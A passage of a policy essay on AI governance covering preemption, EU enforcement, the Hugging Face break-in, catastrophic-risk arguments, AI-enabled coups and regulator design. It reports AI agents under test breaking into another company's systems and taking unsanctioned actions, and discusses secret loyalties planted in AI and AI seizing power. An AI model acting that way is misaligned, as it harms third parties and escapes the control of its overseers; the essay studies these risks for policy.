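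An expiry date reduces this danger. After three years the states would get their powers back unless Congress voted to renew the law, so delay in Congress would no longer keep a bad rule in place. But under the June draft, the federal center that was to license the auditors would have lost its authority at the same time, which could have left the country without state or federal supervision for a while.

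Fiefia would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks and leave fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states. The FRONTIER Act divides responsibility in much the same way. But Fiefia's bill in Utah would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents, and the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would probably have blocked those requirements. Even people who agree that catastrophic risks belong to the federal government can find it hard to hold off on state regulation until a federal law exists.

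Charlie Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal plan for frontier safety so far, but thought its preemption was so broad that the draft would do more harm than good. That assessment seems right. A national minimum would keep most of the draft's benefits with few drawbacks while state laws are this similar. The case for a national maximum would become much stronger if states began to demand incompatible tests, or if there were already a strict federal regulator with its own power to stop models.

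### Who enforces the EU's AI Act?

The EU has already largely centralized its AI rules, but it divided the job of enforcing them. Under its AI Act, adopted in 2024, member states can't add their own general requirements for AI systems unless the Act lets them, as it does for protecting workers.

| Rules | Main enforcer | Enforceable from |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | Member states | August 2025 |
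| Duties for general-purpose models | European Commission | August 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | Member states | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | Member states | Postponed from August 2027 to August 2028 |

The Commission oversees the models themselves, including frontier models. Developers have had duties since August 2025. The strictest apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, which are presumed to pose "systemic risk". Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a voluntary code of practice that gives developers five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach.

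On August 2, 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to fix a problem, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly sales, which would be $900 million for a company with $30 billion in sales. The maximum for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million. Even a small developer could owe the Commission up to €15 million. Companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

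Giving this job to the Commission avoided a problem with the EU's privacy law. Most large American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so Ireland's regulator led the main privacy cases against them, and other countries often complained that it was slow. With the Commission in charge, a frontier developer can't choose its regulator by choosing where to put its office. But if the Commission is too lenient, a stricter national regulator can do little about the developer's model.

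Member states still supervise most uses of AI. For example, a national authority will check whether a bank's credit software treats applicants fairly, and it may know local banks and law better than officials in Brussels. But the states differ in capacity, and many missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities.

The technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were also late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk uses, and the European Parliament and the national governments agreed in time for the August 2026 deadline. So several veto players can act within nine months when they share an approaching deadline and mostly want the same thing, although in this case they were agreeing to a delay.

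### Responses to the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, published a detailed investigation of the agents' behavior within weeks, in August. Governments took longer to act, as the table shows.

| | Response by early December 2026 | Legal power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
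| FTC | Inquiry from the summer, subpoenas confirmed in mid-October | Can act against unfair or deceptive business practices | No announced findings |
| European Commission | Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October | Can evaluate or restrict models and impose large fines | Formal investigation possible in December |
| California | Lawsuit against OpenAI on November 16 | Can ask a court for remedies under state law | Case pending |
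| Congress | Negotiations on bills already under way | Can create new powers | No new law |

The FTC seems to have started first, but its inquiry covers more than the break-in. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency was looking for possible violations of consumer protection law. The FTC can demand documents and testimony, so it has a good chance of finding out what the companies knew. Consumer protection law fits the break-in less well, because Hugging Face was a victim, not a customer OpenAI had misled. The agency may have to show that OpenAI's conduct was unfair to consumers or that the company made false promises about safety.

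California's lawsuit alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The state sued about four months after the break-in. A court can make both sides produce evidence and can publish a reasoned decision, so other developers could learn from the case how careful they have to be, though it could take years.

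SB 53 may have been less useful than it sounds. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that under the state laws, an event mostly counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes actual harm, such as an injury, with an exception for a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a greater catastrophic risk. A break-in that hurts nobody might therefore not count, even though regulators need that kind of early warning. The June House draft would have removed the actual-harm requirement.

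The European Commission has the strongest formal powers of the four, but it got them only after the break-in. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research puts tests like OpenAI's outside the law, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the Act covers models that companies sell but not experiments that go wrong before release. The Commission has less reason than American officials to protect American companies, much as China had little reason to protect Boeing. But it has to consider how the Trump administration, which has threatened tariffs over European technology rules, would respond.

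Congress could have closed these gaps with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23 but had been working on since before the break-in. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary restrict a company's internal use of a model as well as its release. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described the disagreements that stalled the Senate talks as disputes over how far the law should go. They had little to do with whether such incidents were dangerous.

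### Many alarms and slow decisions

The American and European systems are best at detecting problems. Employees, outside evaluators, reporters and state officials can each raise concerns about a frontier developer without the others' permission. California, for example, can sue over a problem even if the FTC hasn't decided that it matters.

People affected by smaller decisions have fewer ways to raise an alarm, especially when the government itself uses the AI. Someone who doesn't know that AI rejected their application can hardly complain about it. Gaikwad and colleagues recount that the federal government told its agencies in 2024 to notify people when AI affected them and let them opt out, then dropped both requirements in its replacement policy in April 2025. They interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council and examined 49 documents from 19 states. North Carolina tells its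 agencies to notify people but gives nobody a right to demand it.

National decisions have been much slower, though the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic took effect within hours. More than four months after OpenAI's agents broke into another company, none of the four institutions had publicly imposed a fine or a binding order. Waiting may be right, since OpenAI could have fixed the problem itself and investigators need time to establish the facts. But subpoenas and lawsuits would have been a poor way to stop an urgent danger.

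The United States and the EU have several enforcers, so a company can't escape scrutiny by winning over just one. The drawback is that OpenAI's lawyers may have to explain the same events to California, the FTC and the Commission, whose staff will duplicate much of each other's work. The investigators could also all end up relying on OpenAI's documents and METR's account, which would weaken the redundancy Landau might have considered useful. Having more enforcers also can't make up for weak follow-through. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review that could verify the implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 AI requirements the federal government had set itself.

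Both systems have shown that they can revise their rules, but they have mostly done so before finding out how the rules work. Colorado replaced its AI Act weeks before it was due to take effect, and the EU postponed its rules on high-risk uses before they applied. Companies said these rules were too burdensome, and they may have been right, but neither government collected any evidence from enforcing them, so other governments can't learn from the experience.

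## Does the prospect of catastrophic AI harm strengthen the case for central control?

A government can learn from its mistakes in regulating hiring software, because a biased program does its harm gradually and employers can stop using it. If one release of an AI model could kill millions of people, the government would learn too late to prevent the deaths. Many people who otherwise distrust central authority accept it for dangers like that.

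Advocates of central control argue that catastrophic AI harm might be irreversible. Regulators usually tighten rules after an accident, but here the first accident might be the disaster, so someone has to stop a dangerous model before its release. That is hard when developers work in many jurisdictions. A careful country can protect its citizens from a careless neighbor's hiring software, but not from a virus designed with that neighbor's AI. On this view, everyone's risk depends on the most permissive jurisdiction, and only an authority over every developer can lower it.

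### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and gray ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. An atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could have built one from glass, metal and a battery.

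His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The default condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too.

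Bostrom called the hypothesis an open question, though he thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He doubted that halting research, changing people's motives or threatening punishment would generally be enough. That left extremely effective policing within states and strong governance among them. He imagined everyone wearing a camera and microphone around the neck, with software to detect suspicious activity. At about $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1% of world output. The system would have to be built in advance, because building it would take years and a new danger might emerge with only days of warning.

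Bostrom described four kinds of danger, and a strong national regulator would help with some more than others.

| Danger | Bostrom's example | Would a strong national regulator help? |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals can easily cause mass destruction | A homemade atomic bomb | Yes, but other countries would need one too |
| States gain by striking first | A nuclear attack that the victim can't answer | Hardly, because governments are the danger |
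| Many small harms add up | Much worse global warming | Partly, but other countries could do nothing |
| A technology has a hidden flaw | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Only if it noticed what the scientists had missed |

AI could probably create any of these dangers. A model that helped anyone design a deadly virus would resemble the homemade bomb. Bostrom named AI as a technology that might give states a reason to strike first, and in that case stronger states could make things worse. He noted that the bloodiest wars have depended on modern states' ability to tax, draft and persuade their people.

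Central control is also little help if the people in charge make the mistake. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb wouldn't contribute to the explosion. Fallout poisoned nearby islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The test was secret, so outside scientists couldn't check the calculation.

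An authority can greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe without covering every developer. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 1% chance per year of releasing something catastrophic. The chance of at least one disaster in 20 years would be 87%. A regulator that made nine of them perfectly safe would reduce it to 18%, which is still terrible. The regulator would achieve less if developers moved to a country it didn't cover.

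In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too heavily on governance. Bostrom did not take a position on whether more surveillance and world government would be worthwhile overall. He acknowledged that a world government would be a "single point of failure" and that, if a harmful ideology captured it, it might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to govern.

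### Ruling without soldiers and officials

Advanced AI could also cause a political disaster that nobody can undo. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argued that AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Even dictators now depend on soldiers to use force and on civil servants to run the government, and these people can refuse.

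Soldiers' reluctance to follow orders mattered in South Korea in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many soldiers carried out their orders slowly, and within about three hours 190 of the 300 members had reached the chamber and voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the next April, it said parliament had been able to vote because citizens resisted and soldiers and police acted halfheartedly. Refusal doesn't always work. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but other commanders obeyed.

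Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could remove this check. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Someone who helps build an AI system could give it a secret loyalty that is hard to detect. Or a few people could keep the strongest AI to themselves and use it for weapons design, strategy and hacking. Wiblin's interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (2025) also covers a route that might not require an army, in which elected leaders use AI to dismantle checks and balances.

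This argument is speculative because it depends on AI becoming better than top human experts at the skills a coup requires, and on governments trusting AI with weapons or administration. But anyone who expects AI to become powerful enough to kill millions of people should take the argument seriously, because both fears involve roughly the same technology.

Irreversibility therefore doesn't favor central control by itself. The earlier calculation of irreversible errors counted bad decisions about models, but a permanent dictatorship is irreversible too. In an invented example, central control cuts the chance of a catastrophic release from 5% to 2% but raises the chance of a lasting dictatorship from 1% to 5%. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the total risk rises from 6% to 7%. If safeguards kept the chance of dictatorship to 2%, the total would instead fall to 4%.

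Much depends on what the central authority controls. A regulator that can only forbid models, like the one the FRONTIER Act proposes, doesn't gain an AI army. A government that takes over the leading models, or keeps them from everyone else, gains the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. The prospect of catastrophe is a good reason to let a government stop any developer in its territory, but a much weaker reason to make the government the only user of the strongest AI.

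Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their strongest systems with several organizations. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Sharing makes theft easier, but concentrating access may not prevent accidents. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* noted that people who seized power through AI would have to trust it and couldn't easily use other people to control it. If the AI had goals of its own, it could then take power from them.

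### Facial recognition and protest in China

Economists have tested a milder version of this fear, that AI helps existing rulers stay in power. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined news-based records of 9,267 incidents of unrest in China from 2014 to 2020 with almost three million government contracts. They found that after unrest in an area, local police bought more facial recognition technology in the next quarter, as well as more high-resolution cameras.

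It is harder to tell whether the technology worked, because police bought more of it where they expected trouble. Beraja and co-authors therefore used the weather, which affects how much people protest and which police can't control. Weather that usually brought more protests had a smaller effect on protest in areas that had already bought a lot of facial recognition.

The contracts also helped the companies. In the two years after winning one, facial recognition companies produced about 49% more software products than before, including products for private customers, and were more likely to export. Beraja and co-authors found no sign that AI companies without contracts suffered. The technology and the government therefore seem to have strengthened each other.

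This is good evidence that surveillance can reduce protest, though the data come from news reports, and censors may have hidden some incidents. Surveillance also did not stop people in several heavily monitored cities from protesting against zero-COVID in November 2022, although police later tracked some of them down. The study is weaker evidence about AI innovation in general, because facial recognition improves with video of faces, which Chinese police have in abundance, while a company that designs drugs or writes software would gain little from such footage. Because local police made these purchases, the results reflect a lack of accountability more than a concentration of decisions in Beijing.

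### The narrow corridor

Some writers think both dangers are real and a free country has to stay between them. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson call this space the narrow corridor. A state that is too strong for its society becomes despotic, and one that is too weak can't protect people. The state and society therefore have to gain capacity together. For example, a government that gets better at collecting taxes needs courts, journalists and voters to get better at checking how it spends the money.

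Bullock and colleagues argue that AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. Cheap surveillance could make the state despotic, while private groups with powerful AI could become too strong for the state to govern. They expect AI to change how officials decide individual cases, how agencies organize their work and how voters influence the government. Their remedies include human oversight, technology that protects privacy and new ways for citizens to take part in decisions.

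One of them, Samuel Hammond, had already argued in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) that AI would probably weaken liberal governments relative to the rest of society, because companies adopt AI faster and constitutional rights limit governments more than companies. If AI became a nearly perfect lie detector, American suspects could still refuse to answer the police, but an employer could secretly analyze a worker's face. Hammond expects governments to be tempted to "clamp down in a totalitarian fashion" once they see AI as a threat to their power. If he is right, a government with too little capacity could panic and become despotic.

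Hammond's best example is Switzerland, one of the world's most decentralized countries. Its 26 cantons have a lot of autonomy, yet it has effective government and a great deal of freedom. Afghanistan also has mountains and strong local loyalties, but its weak state allowed the Taliban to impose order. The comparison suggests that a country can build the capacity it needs without concentrating authority, though Switzerland is much richer and has had far longer to build its institutions.

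AI won't automatically give a government more capacity either. Bullock and colleagues mention a tax department that used AI to find fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms didn't exist, but the department had no clear process for acting on the results, so it often responded late or inconsistently.

The corridor is a useful reminder that not all state power is a threat. But we can't use it to judge whether a particular power is safe, because nobody can measure how close a country is to either edge.

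### Does AI favor closed political systems?

The political scientist Ian Bremmer worries that AI will make this balance harder to keep. In an essay for the Nepali Times, he recalled his "J-curve", which holds that closed autocracies and mature democracies are stable, while countries between them in openness are fragile. He argues that cheap communication helped citizens and open systems in the early internet age, but that large collections of data then shifted power toward the governments and companies that control them. He expects AI to strengthen this trend until closed systems may be more stable than open ones.

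Bremmer's prediction depends on a few organizations keeping control of the strongest models. He thinks democracies can avoid the outcome he predicts only if open-source AI wins, and gives the example of Taiwanese engineers who are building a public model from China's DeepSeek. But he accepts that open models could also help malicious people. It is uncertain whether a few organizations will keep control, since Chinese companies already publish capable models that their government can't recall.

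He also assumes that better surveillance makes a government more stable, which the study of Chinese unrest supports. But a stable government can still make terrible decisions. Mao stayed in power throughout the famine. AI could fix part of that problem, since leaders could now get a good estimate of the harvest from satellite images without relying on local officials. But leaders could still ignore the estimate, and Mao had punished the minister who warned him in person.

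Bremmer's own account of recent history is another reason for doubt. Around 2011, many people thought digital technology would bring down dictators, but within a decade the technology seemed to be helping them. The political effects of AI could reverse just as quickly.

### The pause in cryptography research

A dispute over cryptography, the mathematics that keeps payments and messages secure, shows how central control over a dangerous discovery can work. The New York Times reported on December 3, 2026, that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says the agency wanted to limit further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with it.

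Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on unnamed sources, reported that Google had also paused its research. The sources said the NSA was considering security clearances for researchers and a right to see significant code-breaking results first. On December 8 the agency replied that it was "not slowing down advances in technology", according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). The reported statement didn't address whether the agency had asked for a pause.

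In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the new federal standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies had told the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They announced no pause, and they plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027.

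Secrecy can give other organizations time to replace their encryption too. That time is valuable because a criminal or foreign government can record encrypted messages now and read them once it learns how. Replacing the encryption later won't protect messages already recorded. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that intelligence officials also fear China could steal the research from the companies.

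The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's essay *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) accepts the need for careful disclosure but objects to slowing the research itself. People trust a code because many experts have tried and failed to break it, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay in one country. The essay discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many cryptographers without such an interest would agree with her.

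The history of cryptography supports Goldwasser's point about containment. In 1973 a mathematician at Britain's signals intelligence agency invented a method for sending secret messages that later became essential to the internet. The agency kept it secret, but three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published the same idea four years later. IBM and the NSA kept a code-breaking technique secret for longer. IBM knew about it by 1974, and academics published it only around 1990. This time, two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, so others could soon find them too. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese AI only 90 days behind.

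There is a good case for temporarily withholding the details of an attack, but a much weaker one for stopping American researchers from looking for other attacks. If they stop, defenders may not learn about the next weakness until an attacker has used it.

Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge the government's response. The companies haven't named the affected codes, so outside experts can't check how serious the weaknesses are or which systems people should replace first. On December 2 the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, while three federal bodies said in a joint notice that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two statements. Both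 may be true if an attack would be expensive, but outsiders can't tell whether that is the case.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it both breaks and protects codes. If it saw every important result first, it could use a weakness for spying before helping the public fix it. As VandeHei argues, it may be the only federal agency with enough skilled staff to test the strongest models, so another agency would have to build that capacity first. But skilled staff make mistakes. In 1993 the government proposed the Clipper chip, which used an NSA design to encrypt phone calls while letting officials listen in with legal authorization. The next year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to keep the encryption but block the officials' access.

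The cryptography pause may be only part of what the NSA does. VandeHei reports that the agency sometimes slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them, without saying why it keeps this quiet. An informal request gives a court little to review, and Congress can't debate a policy it doesn't know about, though the government's handling of the encryption problem may well have been the "smart, proactive thinking" VandeHei called it. If Reuters' sources are right, Anthropic's pause has already lasted longer than the 45 days the FRONTIER Act would allow for a first emergency order.

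## Can a government be capable without concentrating authority?

The NSA has the skilled staff to test frontier models, but when it privately asks a company to slow one down, outsiders can't check its reasons. Governments can get expertise and speed in several ways while letting someone independent check the results. The table shows which of the four tasks of regulation each arrangement helps with: detecting a danger, deciding what to do, enforcing the decision and correcting it.

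| Arrangement | Tasks it helps with | Main cost | Where it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accident investigator outside the regulator | Detecting, correcting | Works mostly after someone is hurt | Regulators and legislatures ignored or delayed its advice |
| A regulator outside the ministry that promotes the industry | Deciding, enforcing | Long delays | Japan's missed falsified earthquake data for years |
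| A testing body with no power to block | Detecting | Depends on companies' consent | Nobody has to act on its findings |
| Powers that expire | Correcting | Useful rules can lapse | Renewal became routine |
| Review by courts and auditors after a decision | Correcting | A wrong decision stands until the review ends | Can't undo irreversible harm |

### An investigator that doesn't regulate

A regulator that investigates an accident may have to conclude that its own rules caused it. The US Department of Transportation writes safety rules and runs air traffic control, so an honest investigation will sometimes find the department at fault. The United States avoids this conflict by having the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigate transport accidents. The board began in 1967 as part of the new department, but Congress made it a separate agency in 1974, reasoning that an investigator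 had to be "totally separate and independent from any other", according to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*.

The board has strong powers to investigate accidents. Under the US Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, it can issue subpoenas, which courts enforce, and order other agencies to answer its questions in writing. Its investigators can enter accident sites and inspect company records. No other agency may review its budget request before Congress sees it. People suing for damages can't use the board's conclusions as evidence, which gives companies less reason to fear an investigation.

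But the board can't make anyone follow its advice. The transportation secretary must answer each recommendation within 90 days and may refuse it, but has to give reasons, which the board publishes. For urgent recommendations, the US Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) shortens the deadline to 30 days. Advice can evidently achieve a lot when refusals are public. By 2024 the board had closed about 12,700 of its 15,500 recommendations, and recipients had carried out 82% of those, about two thirds of all it had issued.

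The National Transportation Safety Board's recommendations can take decades to be carried out. The board first called in 1970 for automatic systems to prevent train collisions. Congress required them in 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people, and railroads finished installing them in 2020.

In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. According to *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation* (Shepardson, 2026), the National Transportation Safety Board blamed the FAA, the aviation regulator, for letting helicopters fly close to the airport without safeguards and for not acting on recommendations to move them. The Senate unanimously passed a bill in response, but it fell one vote short of the two-thirds it needed in the House. The House then passed its own bill by 396 votes to 10, and in late July 2026 the two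 chambers were still negotiating. The FAA's head said the agency could act on technology that shares aircraft positions without a new law, but would prefer direction from Congress. The board had explained the crash, but the fixes still depended on the FAA and Congress, which it had no power to command.

AI has no equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). METR published a detailed account of the Hugging Face break-in, but as a private organization it can't subpoena a developer. A public board with the NTSB's powers could demand records from any AI company. The board couldn't block a model or a rule, so it wouldn't add a veto point.

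### Can the investigator stay independent?

The NTSB's independence is weaker than it was. By law, the president needs a good reason to remove a member. President Trump removed the vice chair, Alvin Brown, in 2025, and when Brown sued, the administration argued that this protection was unconstitutional (Fortune, 2025). The Senate approved someone else for his seat while the case was pending (Epstein, *Another NTSB Board Member is Prematurely Dismissed*, 2026). In March 2026 the White House fired another member, Todd Inman, citing reports that he drank on the job and harassed staff, which he denied (Fortune, 2026). With a third member retiring, the five-member board was due to fall to three in October unless the Senate filled a seat (Ryan, *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring*, 2026).

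In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president could fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause, overturning a 1935 precedent. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts's reasoning that officials who use the president's power must answer to the president, who answers to the people. The drawback is that a president can now remove commissioners from the other party and leave their seats empty, as Trump has done at the FTC.

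If Congress set up an independent commission to enforce AI rules, the president could probably fire its members at will. A board that mainly investigates may still have a claim to protection from removal, because Chief Justice Roberts accepted that not every office Congress creates has executive power.

### Japan's new nuclear regulator

After Fukushima, Japan took nuclear safety away from the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In January 2012 the cabinet proposed a new regulator under the environment ministry. Members of parliament thought this regulator wouldn't be independent enough and replaced the cabinet's bill with their own. Their bill created the Nuclear Regulation Authority, a commission that says it has its own staff and a high degree of independence. It is still attached to the environment ministry, but the minister can't direct its decisions.

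The authority opened in September 2012. Its first chairman said that no idle reactor would restart until the authority had written and applied new safety rules (Yurman, 2012, *Japan launches nuclear safety agency*). The first restart under those rules came in August 2015. By early 2026, about 15 of the 54 reactors Japan had before the disaster were back in use, though their owners had decided to scrap many of the others. In 2024, the authority rejected a restart for the first time, because a fault under the reactor might be active.

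Japan burned more imported gas and coal because its regulator was cautious about restarting nuclear reactors. Courts and local governments also delayed restarts.

The authority's worst known failure concerns the Hamaoka plant, in an area where scientists expect a very large earthquake. Its owner, Chubu Electric, applied to restart two reactors there in 2014 and 2015. The company had to estimate how hard the ground might shake, and it told the authority that it had simulated 20 sets of earthquake waves and picked the one closest to the average. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports that employees had picked the wave they wanted and then chosen 19 others that made it look average. Outside lawyers found improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments. Staff had felt pressure from senior managers to manipulate the data, according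 to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). In September 2026 the company withdrew its applications, and its president and chairman said they would resign.

The two reactors had never restarted, so the strict review kept the public safe even though the reviewers had been deceived. But the authority had held the applications for about ten years before it learned of the fraud from a whistleblower. Separating regulation from promotion had removed a reason to ignore bad news, but the authority still depended on the company's numbers. It needed the capacity to run the simulations itself, or at least to choose which ones counted. An AI developer that picks which test runs to report could mislead a regulator in the same way.

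### Testing AI models without the power to block them

Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is the best-known public body that tests frontier models. By 2025 it had over 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year. It looks for dangerous abilities, tries to break models' safeguards, and measures how much a model adds to what a person could already do. In July 2026 it reported that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems or people in 19 cases across ten test runs.

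The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. Its predecessor started with far less money, up to $10 million from Congress in 2024. The two institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI that year under voluntary agreements. The June 2026 executive order then made the NSA's director, not the center, responsible for deciding which models qualify for early government access.

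Companies may share more with a testing body that can't punish them, and such a body can hire experts and start work without waiting for a new law. But the British institute has no legal mandate and tests only what companies choose to submit. It reported in December 2025 that it had found ways around the safeguards of every model it had tested, and no company had to respond. The NTSB can't compel changes either, but it can demand evidence and get a public answer from the transportation secretary. Parliament could give the institute both powers without letting it block anything.

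*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap between expertise and power in many other places. The study covered 101 laws, guidelines and strategies from 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU, Britain, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. These documents named 144 bodies with some role in governing AI. Nearly four in five were older institutions that had added AI to their existing work, and only nine were dedicated AI regulators.

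Of the 31 AI-specific bodies, four have enforcement powers: the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan office that has so far only been proposed in a bill. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates models, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. Six of the 136 provisions on testing were in binding law, and at most two of those applied to a model's developer.

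The study recorded powers on paper, which can overstate or understate an agency's actual power. An agency may lack the staff to use its legal powers. But a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", and a bank that ignores its supervisor's advice on AI may risk its license. Existing supervisors can therefore enforce rules on how banks or hospitals use AI, but they have little power over a foreign company that trains a model.

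A single agency can also have both expertise and the power to block products, and still answer to others. Rost gave the FDA, which regulates medical products, the top rating for accountability in its work on AI medical devices. The agency publishes summaries of its decisions and a database of reported problems, its outside advisers meet in public, and Congress oversees it. This is one person's rating. Most of the 1,250 or more AI devices that the FDA had authorized by early 2025 do something narrow, such as reading scans, and frontier models are much harder to judge. The FDA's early delay of COVID-19 tests also shows how much harm an expert agency can do when it wrongly blocks a product.

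### Powers that expire

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. In Tsebelis's terms, the clause changes the status quo, so every veto player must agree to keep a power rather than to end it. Stockholm's trial of congestion pricing also had a fixed end date, so the charge had stopped before residents voted on it.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress gave the US government broad access to business records, with an expiry date in 2005, and then renewed the power several times. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the NSA was using it to collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls. When the power came up for renewal in 2015, opponents only had to delay the vote for it to expire. It lapsed on June 1, and the next day Congress passed a law that ended the bulk collection. The expiry date did little to limit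 the program while it was secret, but it helped opponents end it once the public knew about it.

A time limit is also a weaker check when the official who holds the power can renew it alone. An American president must renew a national emergency every year but can do so alone, and presidents have renewed the one declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades. The Commerce Secretary could likewise keep renewing an order under the FRONTIER Act, so the order's 90-day limit would restrain a determined Secretary only if judges examined each new finding closely.

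Sunset clauses can also end good laws. An American law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks lapsed in October 2025, during a government shutdown, although both parties supported it. Congress took about six weeks to revive it.

### Auditors and whistleblowers

An audit is an independent check only if the auditor is free to report bad results. Schwab and colleagues found that 90 of the 136 testing provisions relied on self-assessment, while 30 allowed for an independent third party. Even outside auditors may be lenient with the companies that pay them, as critics of Anthropic's draft bill warned.

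In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and three co-authors tested a way to make auditors more independent of the companies they audit. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories polluted less. A state that requires AI audits, as Illinois will from 2028, could assign auditors the same way. It would need enough qualified auditors who don't already work for the developers, and they may be harder to find for AI than for pollution.

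Whistleblowers can reveal what a company hides from its auditors, but they need a regulator they can trust. In 2000 an inspector told Japanese officials that TEPCO was hiding damage at Fukushima, and the officials gave the inspector's name to the company. A quarter of a century later, the regulator that received the Hamaoka tip investigated it. India's AI guidelines propose another way to encourage candor, a national incident database where reporting a problem carries no threat of a penalty.

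### Is every check another veto point?

Defenders of central authority can fairly object that a check before a decision, such as a rule that a court must approve an order to stop a model, would slow the government down. A check afterward doesn't delay the order, and may end it if it was wrong.

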